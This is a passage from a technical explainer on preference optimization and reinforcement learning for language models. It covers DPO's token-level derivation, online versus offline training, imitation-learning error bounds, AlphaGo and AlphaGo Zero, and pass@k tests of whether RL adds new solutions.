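The derivation treats a complete answer as one action, whereas PPO estimates values token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, removed this mismatch by deriving DPO again for individual tokens. With a KL penalty, the best probability for token a after text s is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

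Q*(s, a) is the total future reward, including penalties, from writing token a in state s if every later choice is optimal. V*(s) is a softened maximum of Q* over the possible next tokens, and it approaches the plain maximum used in Q-learning as β shrinks. A language model's logits determine its token probabilities in the same way that Q* determines the optimal policy's, so the logits are the optimal Q-function for *some* reward. DPO adjusts them until that reward fits the labellers' choices.

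The implicit reward then has a meaning at each token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where s′ is the text after adding a. The right-hand side measures how much the token improved the prospects of the answer. Over a whole answer the values in between cancel, which leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for both answers in a pair, so it drops out of the loss.

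Suppose the model's first token decides between plain addition and a shortcut, and the next one decides whether the shortcut is the faulty one (answer B) or the pairing trick (answer C). At β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives these scores:

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a shortcut | 10% | 8.7% | −0.03 |
| Continue with the faulty one | 90% | 14.2% | −0.46 |
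| Continue with pairing | 10% | 85.8% | +0.54 |

The faulty step gets nearly all the blame for B, although the labellers compared only finished answers. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars, and turned the entry-level job into a management position. The scores changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. They present this as a qualitative observation, and a few examples can't show how reliably DPO assigns credit.

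They also used *beam search*, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step instead of one. In their framework, searching for a likely answer under a DPO model amounts to searching for one with a high reward. Keeping five partial answers raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, which looks like the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues found with separate reward models.

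Every language model's logits are the optimal Q-function for some reward, even if the model has only been pretrained, so the token-level derivation doesn't make DPO Q-learning in the ordinary sense. DPO fits a reward, and doing so also gives the best policy for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues state that it does not train a policy to maximize reward.

### Neither imitation nor trial and error

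People who agree on this mathematics still disagree about how to classify DPO. Rafailov and colleagues presented it in 2023 as a way to avoid reinforcement learning. In a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Panchenko reports that DPO strengthened the view that RLHF itself isn't "really" RL. Yet the 2024 derivation describes DPO as inverse Q-learning, which is related to methods that infer a reward from behaviour. Steven Byrnes agrees with Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, that DPO usually has more in common with imitation than with RL. Byrnes adds that how best to classify such borderline cases depends on what one wants to find out. His own interests include where a model's capabilities and misbehaviour come from.

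The comparison with imitation makes sense here because DPO uses a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, and the model being trained never generates its own answers during training. DPO therefore lacks the trial and error that the broad definition of RL requires.

But DPO doesn't reproduce its examples either. A chosen answer may be mediocre, since it only had to be better than the rejected one. When Rafailov and colleagues ran SFT on only the chosen summaries, the model hardly improved, while DPO on the same comparisons improved it a lot. DPO can even make its chosen answers *less* probable. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own answers, equals minus β times a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the policy has changed at all. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen answers first. The 2024 derivation shows that DPO should then lower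 the probability of those answers on average and move it to answers outside the dataset, which imitation would not do.

"Offline RL" is probably the closest label for DPO, because it pursues an RL objective using evaluative feedback on responses that the model being trained did not generate. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, ICLR 2025) argues that RLHF as a whole implicitly imitates the distribution of the preference data. If so, the term "imitation" applies with or without an RL step and doesn't distinguish DPO from RLHF.

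The name of the loss also doesn't show where the data came from. In *online DPO*, the current model writes new answers, a reward model picks a better and a worse one, and the model is trained on the pair with the usual DPO loss. This involves trial and error, a score and fresh data, so it meets the broad definition of RL even though it uses the supposedly RL-free loss.

### Early comparisons with PPO

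According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, DPO appeared when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and it took them until autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. Comparisons from this period are hard to interpret because one side was usually better tuned. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* describes an Nvidia comparison in which PPO did slightly better than DPO. Nvidia had trained DPO with a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, while successful DPO runs used rates around 5 × 10⁻⁷.

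Three papers from 2024 favoured training on fresh samples but explained its advantage differently. Xu, Fu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), constructed a problem with three possible answers in which the reference model never gives the third. DPO can minimize its loss with a policy that gives this third answer 90% of the time. PPO can't learn that policy, because the KL penalty rules out any answer the reference model never gives.

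Something similar can happen in the example of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Suppose labellers compare only A with B and always choose A. The DPO loss then contains no term for C. It falls towards zero as B's probability does, whether A ends up with 100% of the probability or with 10% and C with 90%. The comparisons don't determine a reward model's score for C either. But under RLHF's objective, with β = 0.1, C could reach 90% only if the reward model scored it about 0.67 higher than A, because the penalty applies to every answer the policy generates. DPO's drift towards C happens to help here because C is the pairing trick, but the loss would allow the same drift if C were gibberish.

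In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a clear advantage for online methods and concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain it alone. Offline training produced models that were better at telling which of two answers people prefer but worse at writing good answers, while online training did the reverse. This counts against the idea that a good implicit reward automatically produces a good policy.

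Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), point out that sampling fresh answers and pushing down bad ones both make an objective *mode-seeking*, meaning it concentrates probability on some of the best answers instead of spreading it over everything in the data. SFT on good answers uses neither method. This fits the weak result of SFT on chosen summaries, and it suggests that offline DPO, which also pushes down bad answers, already has part of what makes RL effective.

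### When RL should add nothing

Swamy and colleagues (2025) began by proving that the RL step is redundant under certain conditions. Their proof uses the fact that any policy can serve as a reward model by scoring each answer by its log-probability. They call this kind of reward model *local* because its score is a sum over tokens, whereas an ordinary reward model is *global* because it reads the whole answer before outputting one number.

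Suppose that the local and global models can express exactly the same scores. Fitting either kind to the comparisons means minimizing the same loss over the same set of functions, so both find the same scores. RLHF then looks for the policy that best fits those scores. Since the scores are already the log-probabilities of a policy, RL returns that policy. With a reference model, the same argument leads to DPO's solution if the network can represent the best policies. The result holds for any number of comparisons, however narrow, but it assumes perfect optimization.

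A companion result shows that fresh samples can change the average update only if something distinguishes good ones from bad. SPIN is an online method that treats human demonstrations as chosen answers and the model's own samples as rejected ones. In a simplified, linear version, its average update is the same as SFT's. The model's samples all get the same negative weight, so their contributions cancel on average. This happens because probabilities must sum to one, which makes the average of ∇ log π over a model's own samples zero.

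Swamy and colleagues then tested the theory on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used the DPO loss with the same settings in both arms, so that differences between PPO and DPO would not confuse the result. The offline arm, which they spent a long time tuning, trained on the human comparisons. For the online arm, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same SFT model, and then sampled 25 summaries per prompt. The summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest became the new pair.

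Online training did better than offline training, although the theory predicts no difference. The gap in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the number of human comparisons varied. Online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human data, and a second pass of offline DPO did not match this improvement. Measuring the training objective directly, without GPT-4o, gave the same ranking.

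"Online" has a weaker meaning here than in PPO, which draws new samples from the model as it trains. Swamy and colleagues drew all their samples in one batch from the starting model, so their experiment shows how much a single round of the model's own attempts helps.

### Why the detour through a reward model helps

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations, some from earlier papers, and find each of them insufficient:

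| Explanation for the online advantage | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons, so they contain no new information about preferences |
| Offline training fails to keep the model close to the reference | Both arms used the same regularizer, and adding a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap in earlier work |
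| Fresh samples make the optimization easier | Nearly tripling the prompts for online training brought almost no improvement |
| Reward models can learn from more varied data than policies can | Online training still improved the offline DPO model when all the data came from the SFT model |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar answers better | They also judge familiar answers better, which itself needs explaining |

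In a comparison of three ways of scoring summaries, global reward models predicted held-out preferences best, local ones did worse, and DPO's implicit rewards did worst. The ranking was the same when each model was used to pick the best of many samples. All three started from the same SFT model and were trained on the same data, so a global score seems to be easier to learn than a sum over tokens.

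One proposed explanation for why preference training does worse without RL is a *generation–verification gap*: checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the goal without going through a wall, while a policy needs the right direction at every square. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn than complicated ones, a set of comparisons too small to determine the policy may still be enough to learn the reward model. RL then computes the policy from the reward model. DPO has to learn the more complicated function directly from the comparisons, because its token scores are a Q-function and so depend on how each unfinished answer will turn out.

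This account explains how the equivalence proof can be correct even though the two methods give different results in practice. Every reward corresponds to a policy and vice versa, but translating a reward into a policy means solving an RL problem. Offline training searches among all policies, while RLHF searches only among those that are best for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would give the same result if it were restricted to those policies, but nobody knows how to impose that restriction without learning the reward first.

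Judging summaries does seem to be simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if this gap were closed, and they tested this in two ways. They shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, and online training then gained at most about 1 point over offline DPO. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference text. Judging by that measure requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knows it can just write it down. Online training gained nothing in this test, although an extra pass of offline DPO still improved the score slightly, so the models still had room to improve.

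Both predictions came true, but each result has another plausible explanation. Two-word summaries from the same model are likely to be very similar, which leaves little difference between the best and worst of 25. ROUGE-L is a hard rule for a reward model to learn, so the reward model may have been inaccurate. The account also predicts that the online advantage vanishes with enough comparisons. The gap didn't shrink as the data grew, and Swamy and colleagues infer that the dataset was still far too small. This is possible, but then a constant gap can't count as evidence against their account. They claim only to have found the least evidence against this explanation. A stronger test would be whether the advantage grows, as they predict, in tasks with many turns or long plans.

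### Fresh samples, reward model and loss

PPO and offline DPO differ in their samples, their labels and their loss, so a direct comparison can't show which of these matters. The more controlled comparisons change fewer things at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss: DPO instead of SFT on chosen answers | Human comparisons | DPO is much better |
| Unscored fresh samples added (linear SPIN) | Demonstrations | No change in the average update |
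| Fresh samples with reward-model labels instead of human comparisons | DPO loss, starting model | Online is 10 to 12 points better |
| Reward-model labels instead of GPT-4o labels | DPO loss, answers from the SFT model | Roughly equal |
| Global reward model instead of DPO's implicit reward | Human comparisons, starting model | The global model ranks answers better |

Making rejected answers less likely accounts for a large part of the benefit, and it needs no RL. The row on labels suggests that Swamy and colleagues may be too quick to dismiss the value of the model's own samples. The original human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. When the offline data came from the SFT model itself, a first round of online training no longer had an advantage. The source of the answers therefore probably explains part of the 10 to 12 points, as *Understanding the performance gap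 between online and offline alignment algorithms* would suggest. This evidence is imperfect, because GPT-4o both labelled the offline data and judged the result, which favours the offline arm. A later round of online training, with samples from the improved model, still helped.

Probably none of the online gain comes from finding rare strategies. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a *temperature* of 0.1, which makes likely tokens even likelier by raising the odds between any two of them to the tenth power. If a single token decided between A and C, odds of 90 to 1 would become more than 10¹⁹ to 1, and 25 samples would almost certainly not include the pairing trick. Using the reward model to choose among summaries that were already highly probable under the starting model was enough to beat offline training.

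## What trial and error can find that demonstrations do not contain

A model can improve a good deal by selecting among answers it already gives often, but the stronger claim for reinforcement learning is that it finds strategies its demonstrators never used. For that to happen, the learner must sometimes produce the new strategy, the reward must score it above the alternatives, and the update must make it more probable.

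### When one of the conditions fails

In the three-answer example, the model produces answer C, the pairing trick, about once in every hundred attempts. It has a 63% chance of producing C at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. As a rule of thumb, a strategy with probability p needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A reader's comment on Dwarkesh Patel's blog quotes the same calculation for an untrained language model, which would need around 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of producing the correct next token. If C's probability were exactly zero, the model would never produce it.

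In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) advises checking whether a task is reachable at all if a model earns some reward but stops solving more problems. When Verma tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole code repositories, training became stable but the model learned nothing. Verma then switched to on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects the student's own attempts.

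The reward can also fail to favor a good strategy. Suppose a reward model gives the unfamiliar C only 0.4, while A keeps its 0.5 and B its 0. The average reward is then 0.454, which is above C's reward, so each time the model produces the pairing trick, the update makes it rarer. This can happen less directly even with a perfectly accurate checker: a program that compares the total with 5,050 gives A and C the same reward of 1. Training with that reward removes B's mistakes but does not favor pairing over long addition, so C stays rare. To make C more common, the reward would have to include something that pairing improves, such as the length of the answer.

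As noted earlier, some updates don't reinforce C enough. A filter with a fixed threshold leaves it at 1.1%, and a KL penalty with β = 0.25 leaves it at 7.5%. An update can also make a good strategy rarer for a while because the strategy starts the same way as a bad one. Suppose again that the model chooses between plain addition and a shortcut with its first token, and, if it takes a shortcut, between the faulty one and pairing with its next token. Nine out of ten shortcuts are faulty at first, so starting with a shortcut earns 0.1 on average, while addition earns 0.5. A policy gradient therefore makes shortcuts rarer while the model is still learning which shortcut works.

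If each of these choices has its own logits and there is no sampling noise, the share of answers that start with a shortcut falls from 10% to about 0.35% before pairing becomes as likely as the faulty step. C's probability falls to about 0.15%, at which point only about one in seven batches of 100 answers would contain it. With unlimited sampling, C still becomes dominant eventually, but a real run could easily stop before then.

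### How small mistakes add up

In imitation learning, a model's mistakes can compound over a long task, and the demonstrators' skill limits how well the model can do. These two faults are easy to confuse, but compounding mistakes make a model less reliable and have little to do with discovering new behavior.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell on the damage. Let T be the number of steps, J the total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and π* the expert's policy. If the imitator π departs from the expert at an average rate ε in the states the expert visits, then

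$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the imitator's extra cost can average 10 per run. This worst case occurs when all its errors fall on the first step and it never recovers. An error rate of 0.001 averaged over 100 steps allows it to go wrong on the first step in 10% of runs, and each of those runs then has an extra cost of 100. If each error affected only its own step, the average extra cost would be 0.1.

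Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger in the same paper to address this. In repeated rounds, an expert corrects the learner in the states the learner itself reaches. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

If a policy errs at rate ε in the states its own actions lead to, its extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the same error rate and length give a bound of 0.1 instead of 10. DAgger gets close to this guarantee after enough rounds, and it outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

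Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the contrast between the two formulas is partly misleading. The quadratic bound is stated for a given error rate, whereas they analyzed how well an imitator does after a given number of demonstrations. They assumed that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the learner's network can represent the expert's policy, and that the network, like a language model, uses the same weights at every step.

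Under these assumptions, if an imitator minimizes the usual log-probability loss on n demonstrations, the probability that it departs from the expert anywhere in a run is at most a constant divided by n, however long the run is. A departure reduces the total reward by at most T, so doubling the length of the task doubles the possible reduction instead of quadrupling it. The proof compares whole runs rather than single steps. The imitator and the expert behave identically until their first disagreement, so they reach the same states until then, and moving from the expert's states to the imitator's adds no extra penalty.

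Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on this, even when every mistake is easy to correct. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall as a share of total reward did not grow with the length of the task. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

The theory has limits. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length, although the same is true of interactive methods in the worst case. This matters for language models because human writers vary in what they write next. A network that can't represent the expert exactly may also still gain from corrections in practice.

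### The demonstrators' ceiling

All these results compare the imitator with the expert. When ε is zero, the right-hand side of the bound still contains J(π*), so a perfect imitator performs exactly as well as the expert.

In the three-answer example, the demonstrators use A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, which earns 0.475 on average. A model trained on a million demonstrations copies this behaviour more exactly than one trained on a thousand, but its average reward still settles at 0.475. DAgger doesn't help, because an expert who has never seen pairing would steer the model towards addition. More data raises the average reward an imitator can reach only if some of the new demonstrators are better. If one in a thousand used the pairing trick, an exact imitator would use it in one answer out of a thousand.

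### AlphaGo and the network it started from

Go is a fairly clean test of whether trial and error can exceed this limit, because the same kind of network can be trained either to imitate human moves or to win. The rules also determine the winner unambiguously, which is why Karpathy contrasted AlphaGo with RLHF.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on unseen positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. They then copied its weights into a second network and trained the copy further with a policy gradient. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game.

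The RL network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised network it started from. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the RL network didn't look ahead. The best previous network trained only on human games won 11% against Pachi.

The 80% figure is more useful because the two networks had the same structure and differed only in the extra training. Learning from wins improved on a good imitator, but the RL network may have done this without finding new strategies, by no longer making the mistakes it had copied from people.

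The complete AlphaGo combined its networks with a tree search, which plays out possible continuations before choosing a move. The supervised network was better at suggesting moves for this search than the RL network, even though the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. The RL network was instead used to play games against itself, and a third network learned from those games to predict the winner from a given position.

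In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game has since become the standard example of a machine discovery. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake, and DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Patel cites the move as an example of RL teaching a model an entirely new strategy. A commenter on Dwarkesh objects that AlphaGo's network learned by supervised imitation of a version of itself improved by search.

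The objection fits the later AlphaGo Zero. The program that played Lee Sedol was similar to the 2016 design, in which a network trained on human games proposes moves and the search can still promote an unlikely one if it seems to lead to a win. Move 37 is therefore evidence for self-play and search combined, and we can't credit it to policy gradient training alone.

### Learning Go without human games

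In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, did away with human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and the rules. For every move, it ran 1,600 simulations guided by its network, which outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. Moves that looked promising received more visits, and the share of visits gave a new set of move probabilities, usually much stronger than the network's own. The program played a move drawn from these probabilities, and at the end of the game the rules determined the winner. Training then minimized

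$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, π_search contains the search's move probabilities and π_θ the network's.

This design makes the program likely to produce new moves. A quarter of the initial weighting in each search is random noise, so the program may try any legal move, and the search can still reject the bad ones. Self-play also matches the program with an opponent of equal strength, so even a beginner that plays at random wins about half its games. Against a champion, it would lose every game and have nothing to reinforce.

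For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture on human games. They used the same loss, but the target was the human's move instead of the search probabilities, and predicting the winner had less weight. This network predicted 60.4% of human moves on the Go server's test set. It played better than the self-play network at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games, but the self-play program defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, the self-play program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

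Past a certain level, predicting human moves more accurately is a poor guide to playing well. Trial and error can also find new strategies. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences, known as joseki, and later favored variations that professionals had not known.

It is less clear whether starting from human games does harm. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but began with human games. It also used handcrafted descriptions of the board, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data.

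The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that AI based on RL can perform much better than AI that relies on human expertise, in a commentary quoted by Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). This is hard to dispute for Go, which has a perfect test of success and where self-play provides a steady stream of wins to learn from. But a language model facing a fixed set of hard problems may never produce a first success.

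### What made AlphaGo Zero reinforcement learning

The second term of AlphaGo Zero's loss is the supervised fine-tuning loss, with the search providing the move probabilities that the network learns to imitate. Training never used a policy gradient update. If the form of the update determined whether a method counts as reinforcement learning, AlphaGo Zero, the best-known success of reinforcement learning, would count as imitation learning.

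Silver and colleagues classify the method as *policy iteration*, a classic RL procedure that alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it. Game results provide the estimates, the search provides the improvement, and the supervised step trains the network to reproduce that improvement. The next search starts from a better network and produces better training targets.

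The repetition matters because it let AlphaGo Zero's teacher improve along with the network. Silver and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a network learned to play Atari games by imitating a tree search that stayed fixed and did not use the trained network. That network was limited by its teacher, just as a network trained on human games is.

The three-answer example shows how much the source of the target matters. A search that tried each answer once would get rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 and could put nearly all the weight on C. Imitating that target exactly would then achieve in one round what took the policy gradient more than 300 steps. With the human demonstrations as the target, the same loss would teach the model to use A. AlphaGo Zero learned from fresh attempts and from wins and losses, so it meets the broad definition of RL. Repeated filtered fine-tuning works in much the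 same way, but it only selects among finished answers, which usually improves on the current policy less than a deep search does.

### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

The limit that demonstrations place on an imitator is less strict than the bounds suggest. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter language models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character and never saw a board or the rules. Each model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating, and its own rating came from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

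The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a sampling temperature close to zero, where they nearly always played the most probable move. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the highest rating in its data.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the others split evenly among three blunders. An exact imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most common move, which is the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting, an exact imitator can't beat its best demonstrator without lowering the temperature, because it performs at the demonstrators' average.

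Most of the improvement came from a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders. The vote also works only if different players make different mistakes. If half the players make the same mistake in a position, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the third model did not improve on its data, since stronger players' moves varied less in the common positions the researchers could check.

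The three-answer example separates this kind of gain from discovery:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators, and an exact imitator of them | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.475 |
| The same imitator at a temperature near zero | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| RL with unlimited sampling and no KL penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The imitator at low temperature beats its demonstrators because it no longer makes the mistake that a few of them made. But it can only choose among the answers they gave, and none of them gave C. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction and say that their results are no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

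Removing errors may also explain part of the 2016 RL network's 80% win rate, since its opponent sampled moves from human-like probabilities and so would sometimes blunder as humans do. This is a much weaker explanation for AlphaGo Zero's advantage, because its human-trained rival also used a search that could reject blunders.

Imitation can still produce sequences that nobody demonstrated. In the earlier example with five states, the data contain each of the four moves once. An exact imitator that starts at s1 therefore takes the best route, s1 → s2 → s3, a quarter of the time, although no trajectory in the data contains it. It takes the worst route, s1 → s2 → s5, just as often, and without a reward, further training on the same data does not change these frequencies.

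## Testing by repeated sampling whether training added new solutions

When a model trained with RL gives a correct answer that no demonstration contained, the base model (the model before RL) may already have been able to give that answer, but too rarely for anyone to notice. Researchers check whether RL added the solution by sampling both models hundreds or thousands of times on each problem.

### Pass@k and how to estimate it

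The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Suppose that only C counts as correct in the three-answer example. The base model then scores 1% at k = 1, 47% at k = 64 and 92% at k = 256. RL could turn C into the model's usual answer, but the score at 256 would show that the base model could already reach it.

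Pass@k counts the problems a model solves, regardless of method. If the checker accepts any solution that reaches 5,050, then A is also correct, and the base model scores 91% on its first attempt. A model could later discover the pairing trick, and its pass@k would hardly change.

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers draw n samples and count the c correct ones. Putting c/n in place of p in the formula gives scores that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses an estimator without this bias:

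$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers, drawn from the n without putting any back, are all wrong. If a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. With two samples, the naive formula gives 0, 75% or 100% for zero, one or two correct answers, for an expected value of 62.5%. The estimator gives 0, 100% or 100%, for an expected value of 75%.

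With n = 200 and c = 2, pass@100 is 1 − (100/200)(99/199), or about 75%. Programs multiply fractions like these because the binomial coefficients can have 59 digits. *CodeGen* (2022) warns about this numerical problem and drew 200 samples per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Drawing exactly k samples takes less compute, but each problem's score is then either 0 or 1, which makes the score noisy.

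The value of k determines how rare a solution can be and still count. A small k measures reliability, while at a large k even a solution that appears once in a hundred attempts gets almost full credit. Failing every attempt never quite proves that a model can't solve a problem, because zero successes in n samples only rules out success rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 1.2% for 256 samples and 0.02% for 16,384.

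### Why the curves cross

If RL only makes known solutions more reliable, the trained model should lead when k, the number of samples per problem, is small, and the base model should catch up as k grows. Often the base model overtakes it. This can happen when RL makes some problems harder to solve. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, which the base model solves 10% and 1% of the time. After RL the rates are 90% and 0%, so the trained model never solves the second problem, however many samples it gets.

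| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The curves cross at about 18 attempts. RL made the model much better at the easier problem, but the model lost the ability to solve the harder one. With eight rollouts per problem, all eight attempts at the harder problem fail 92% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from it. Meanwhile, training on the easier problem changes weights that the model uses for both.

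A crossing shows that the trained model solves fewer problems in total at large k, but it may still solve some new ones. A model that gains ten problems and loses thirty produces the same curve as one that loses twenty and gains none.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, to versions of each that others had trained by GRPO on school and competition problems. They added two models known for strong results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American competition. They used six mathematics benchmarks. They also compared models on programming, including a 14-billion-parameter coding model, and on questions about images.

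The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), in some cases by nearly 30 points. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, so Yue and colleagues stress that the base models succeeded at practical values of k, such as 128 or 1,024.

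They also compared six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found only minor differences. With one attempt per problem, the trained models still solved far fewer problems than the base model did with 256. So these algorithms hadn't even made full use of the solutions the base model could already find.

Part of the crossing could come from the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and *top-p sampling* at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until they make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. If a single token decided between A, B and C, the temperature would raise A to 98%, and top-p would then discard B and C, so the base model would never produce C, however large k was. Top-p cuts off rare answers from both models, but RL has usually concentrated the trained model's probabilities already, so the trained model may lose more of them.

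By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, often produced models that solved problems their base models didn't. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and RL more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt and the SFT model solved 36.0%, but with 256 attempts the SFT model solved 66.9% and the DAPO model 55.2%. The SFT model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer than the base model on four.

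So imitation widened the range of solvable problems more than RL did, which shows that these base models could learn more than they did from RL. In distillation the teacher supplies the new solutions, so this isn't evidence that models discover any through imitation.

### Can RL leave the base model's support?

There is also a theoretical argument that RL on a model's own samples can't add solutions. A model's *support* is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. An answer that starts at zero stays there, as in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so RL could only redistribute probability among answers in the support.

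The reasoning is valid, but a real language model has almost no answers outside its support, because the softmax function that turns its logits into probabilities never outputs exactly zero. Wu and colleagues point out that many correct answers are still so unlikely that nobody will ever sample them, and that training can in principle make such an answer likely enough to observe.

RL is therefore limited by how many attempts it can sample, and in practice it can't rely on finding an answer that appears once in a billion attempts. But RL can also raise the probability of an answer it has never sampled. A model that learns to pair numbers in one sum becomes more likely to try pairing in another, even if all its attempts at the other sum have failed.

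To see how far the limit holds in practice, Wu and colleagues counted the problems that only the base model solved and those that only the trained model solved. They mainly tested ProRL, Liu and colleagues' 2025 recipe for unusually long RL runs. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and uses GRPO with several additions, including a KL penalty whose reference model is periodically replaced with a newer one. Four of ProRL's developers also worked on *The Invisible Leash*.

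Given 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did. Only 9 of the 48 were in mathematics, and the rest came from areas such as logic puzzles and code. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL had a 96% success rate with one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried.

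These results rule out an absolute limit, at least for the numbers of attempts researchers can feasibly run. They also show that even a training recipe designed to maintain exploration lost more than three problems for each one it gained.

### Lucky guesses

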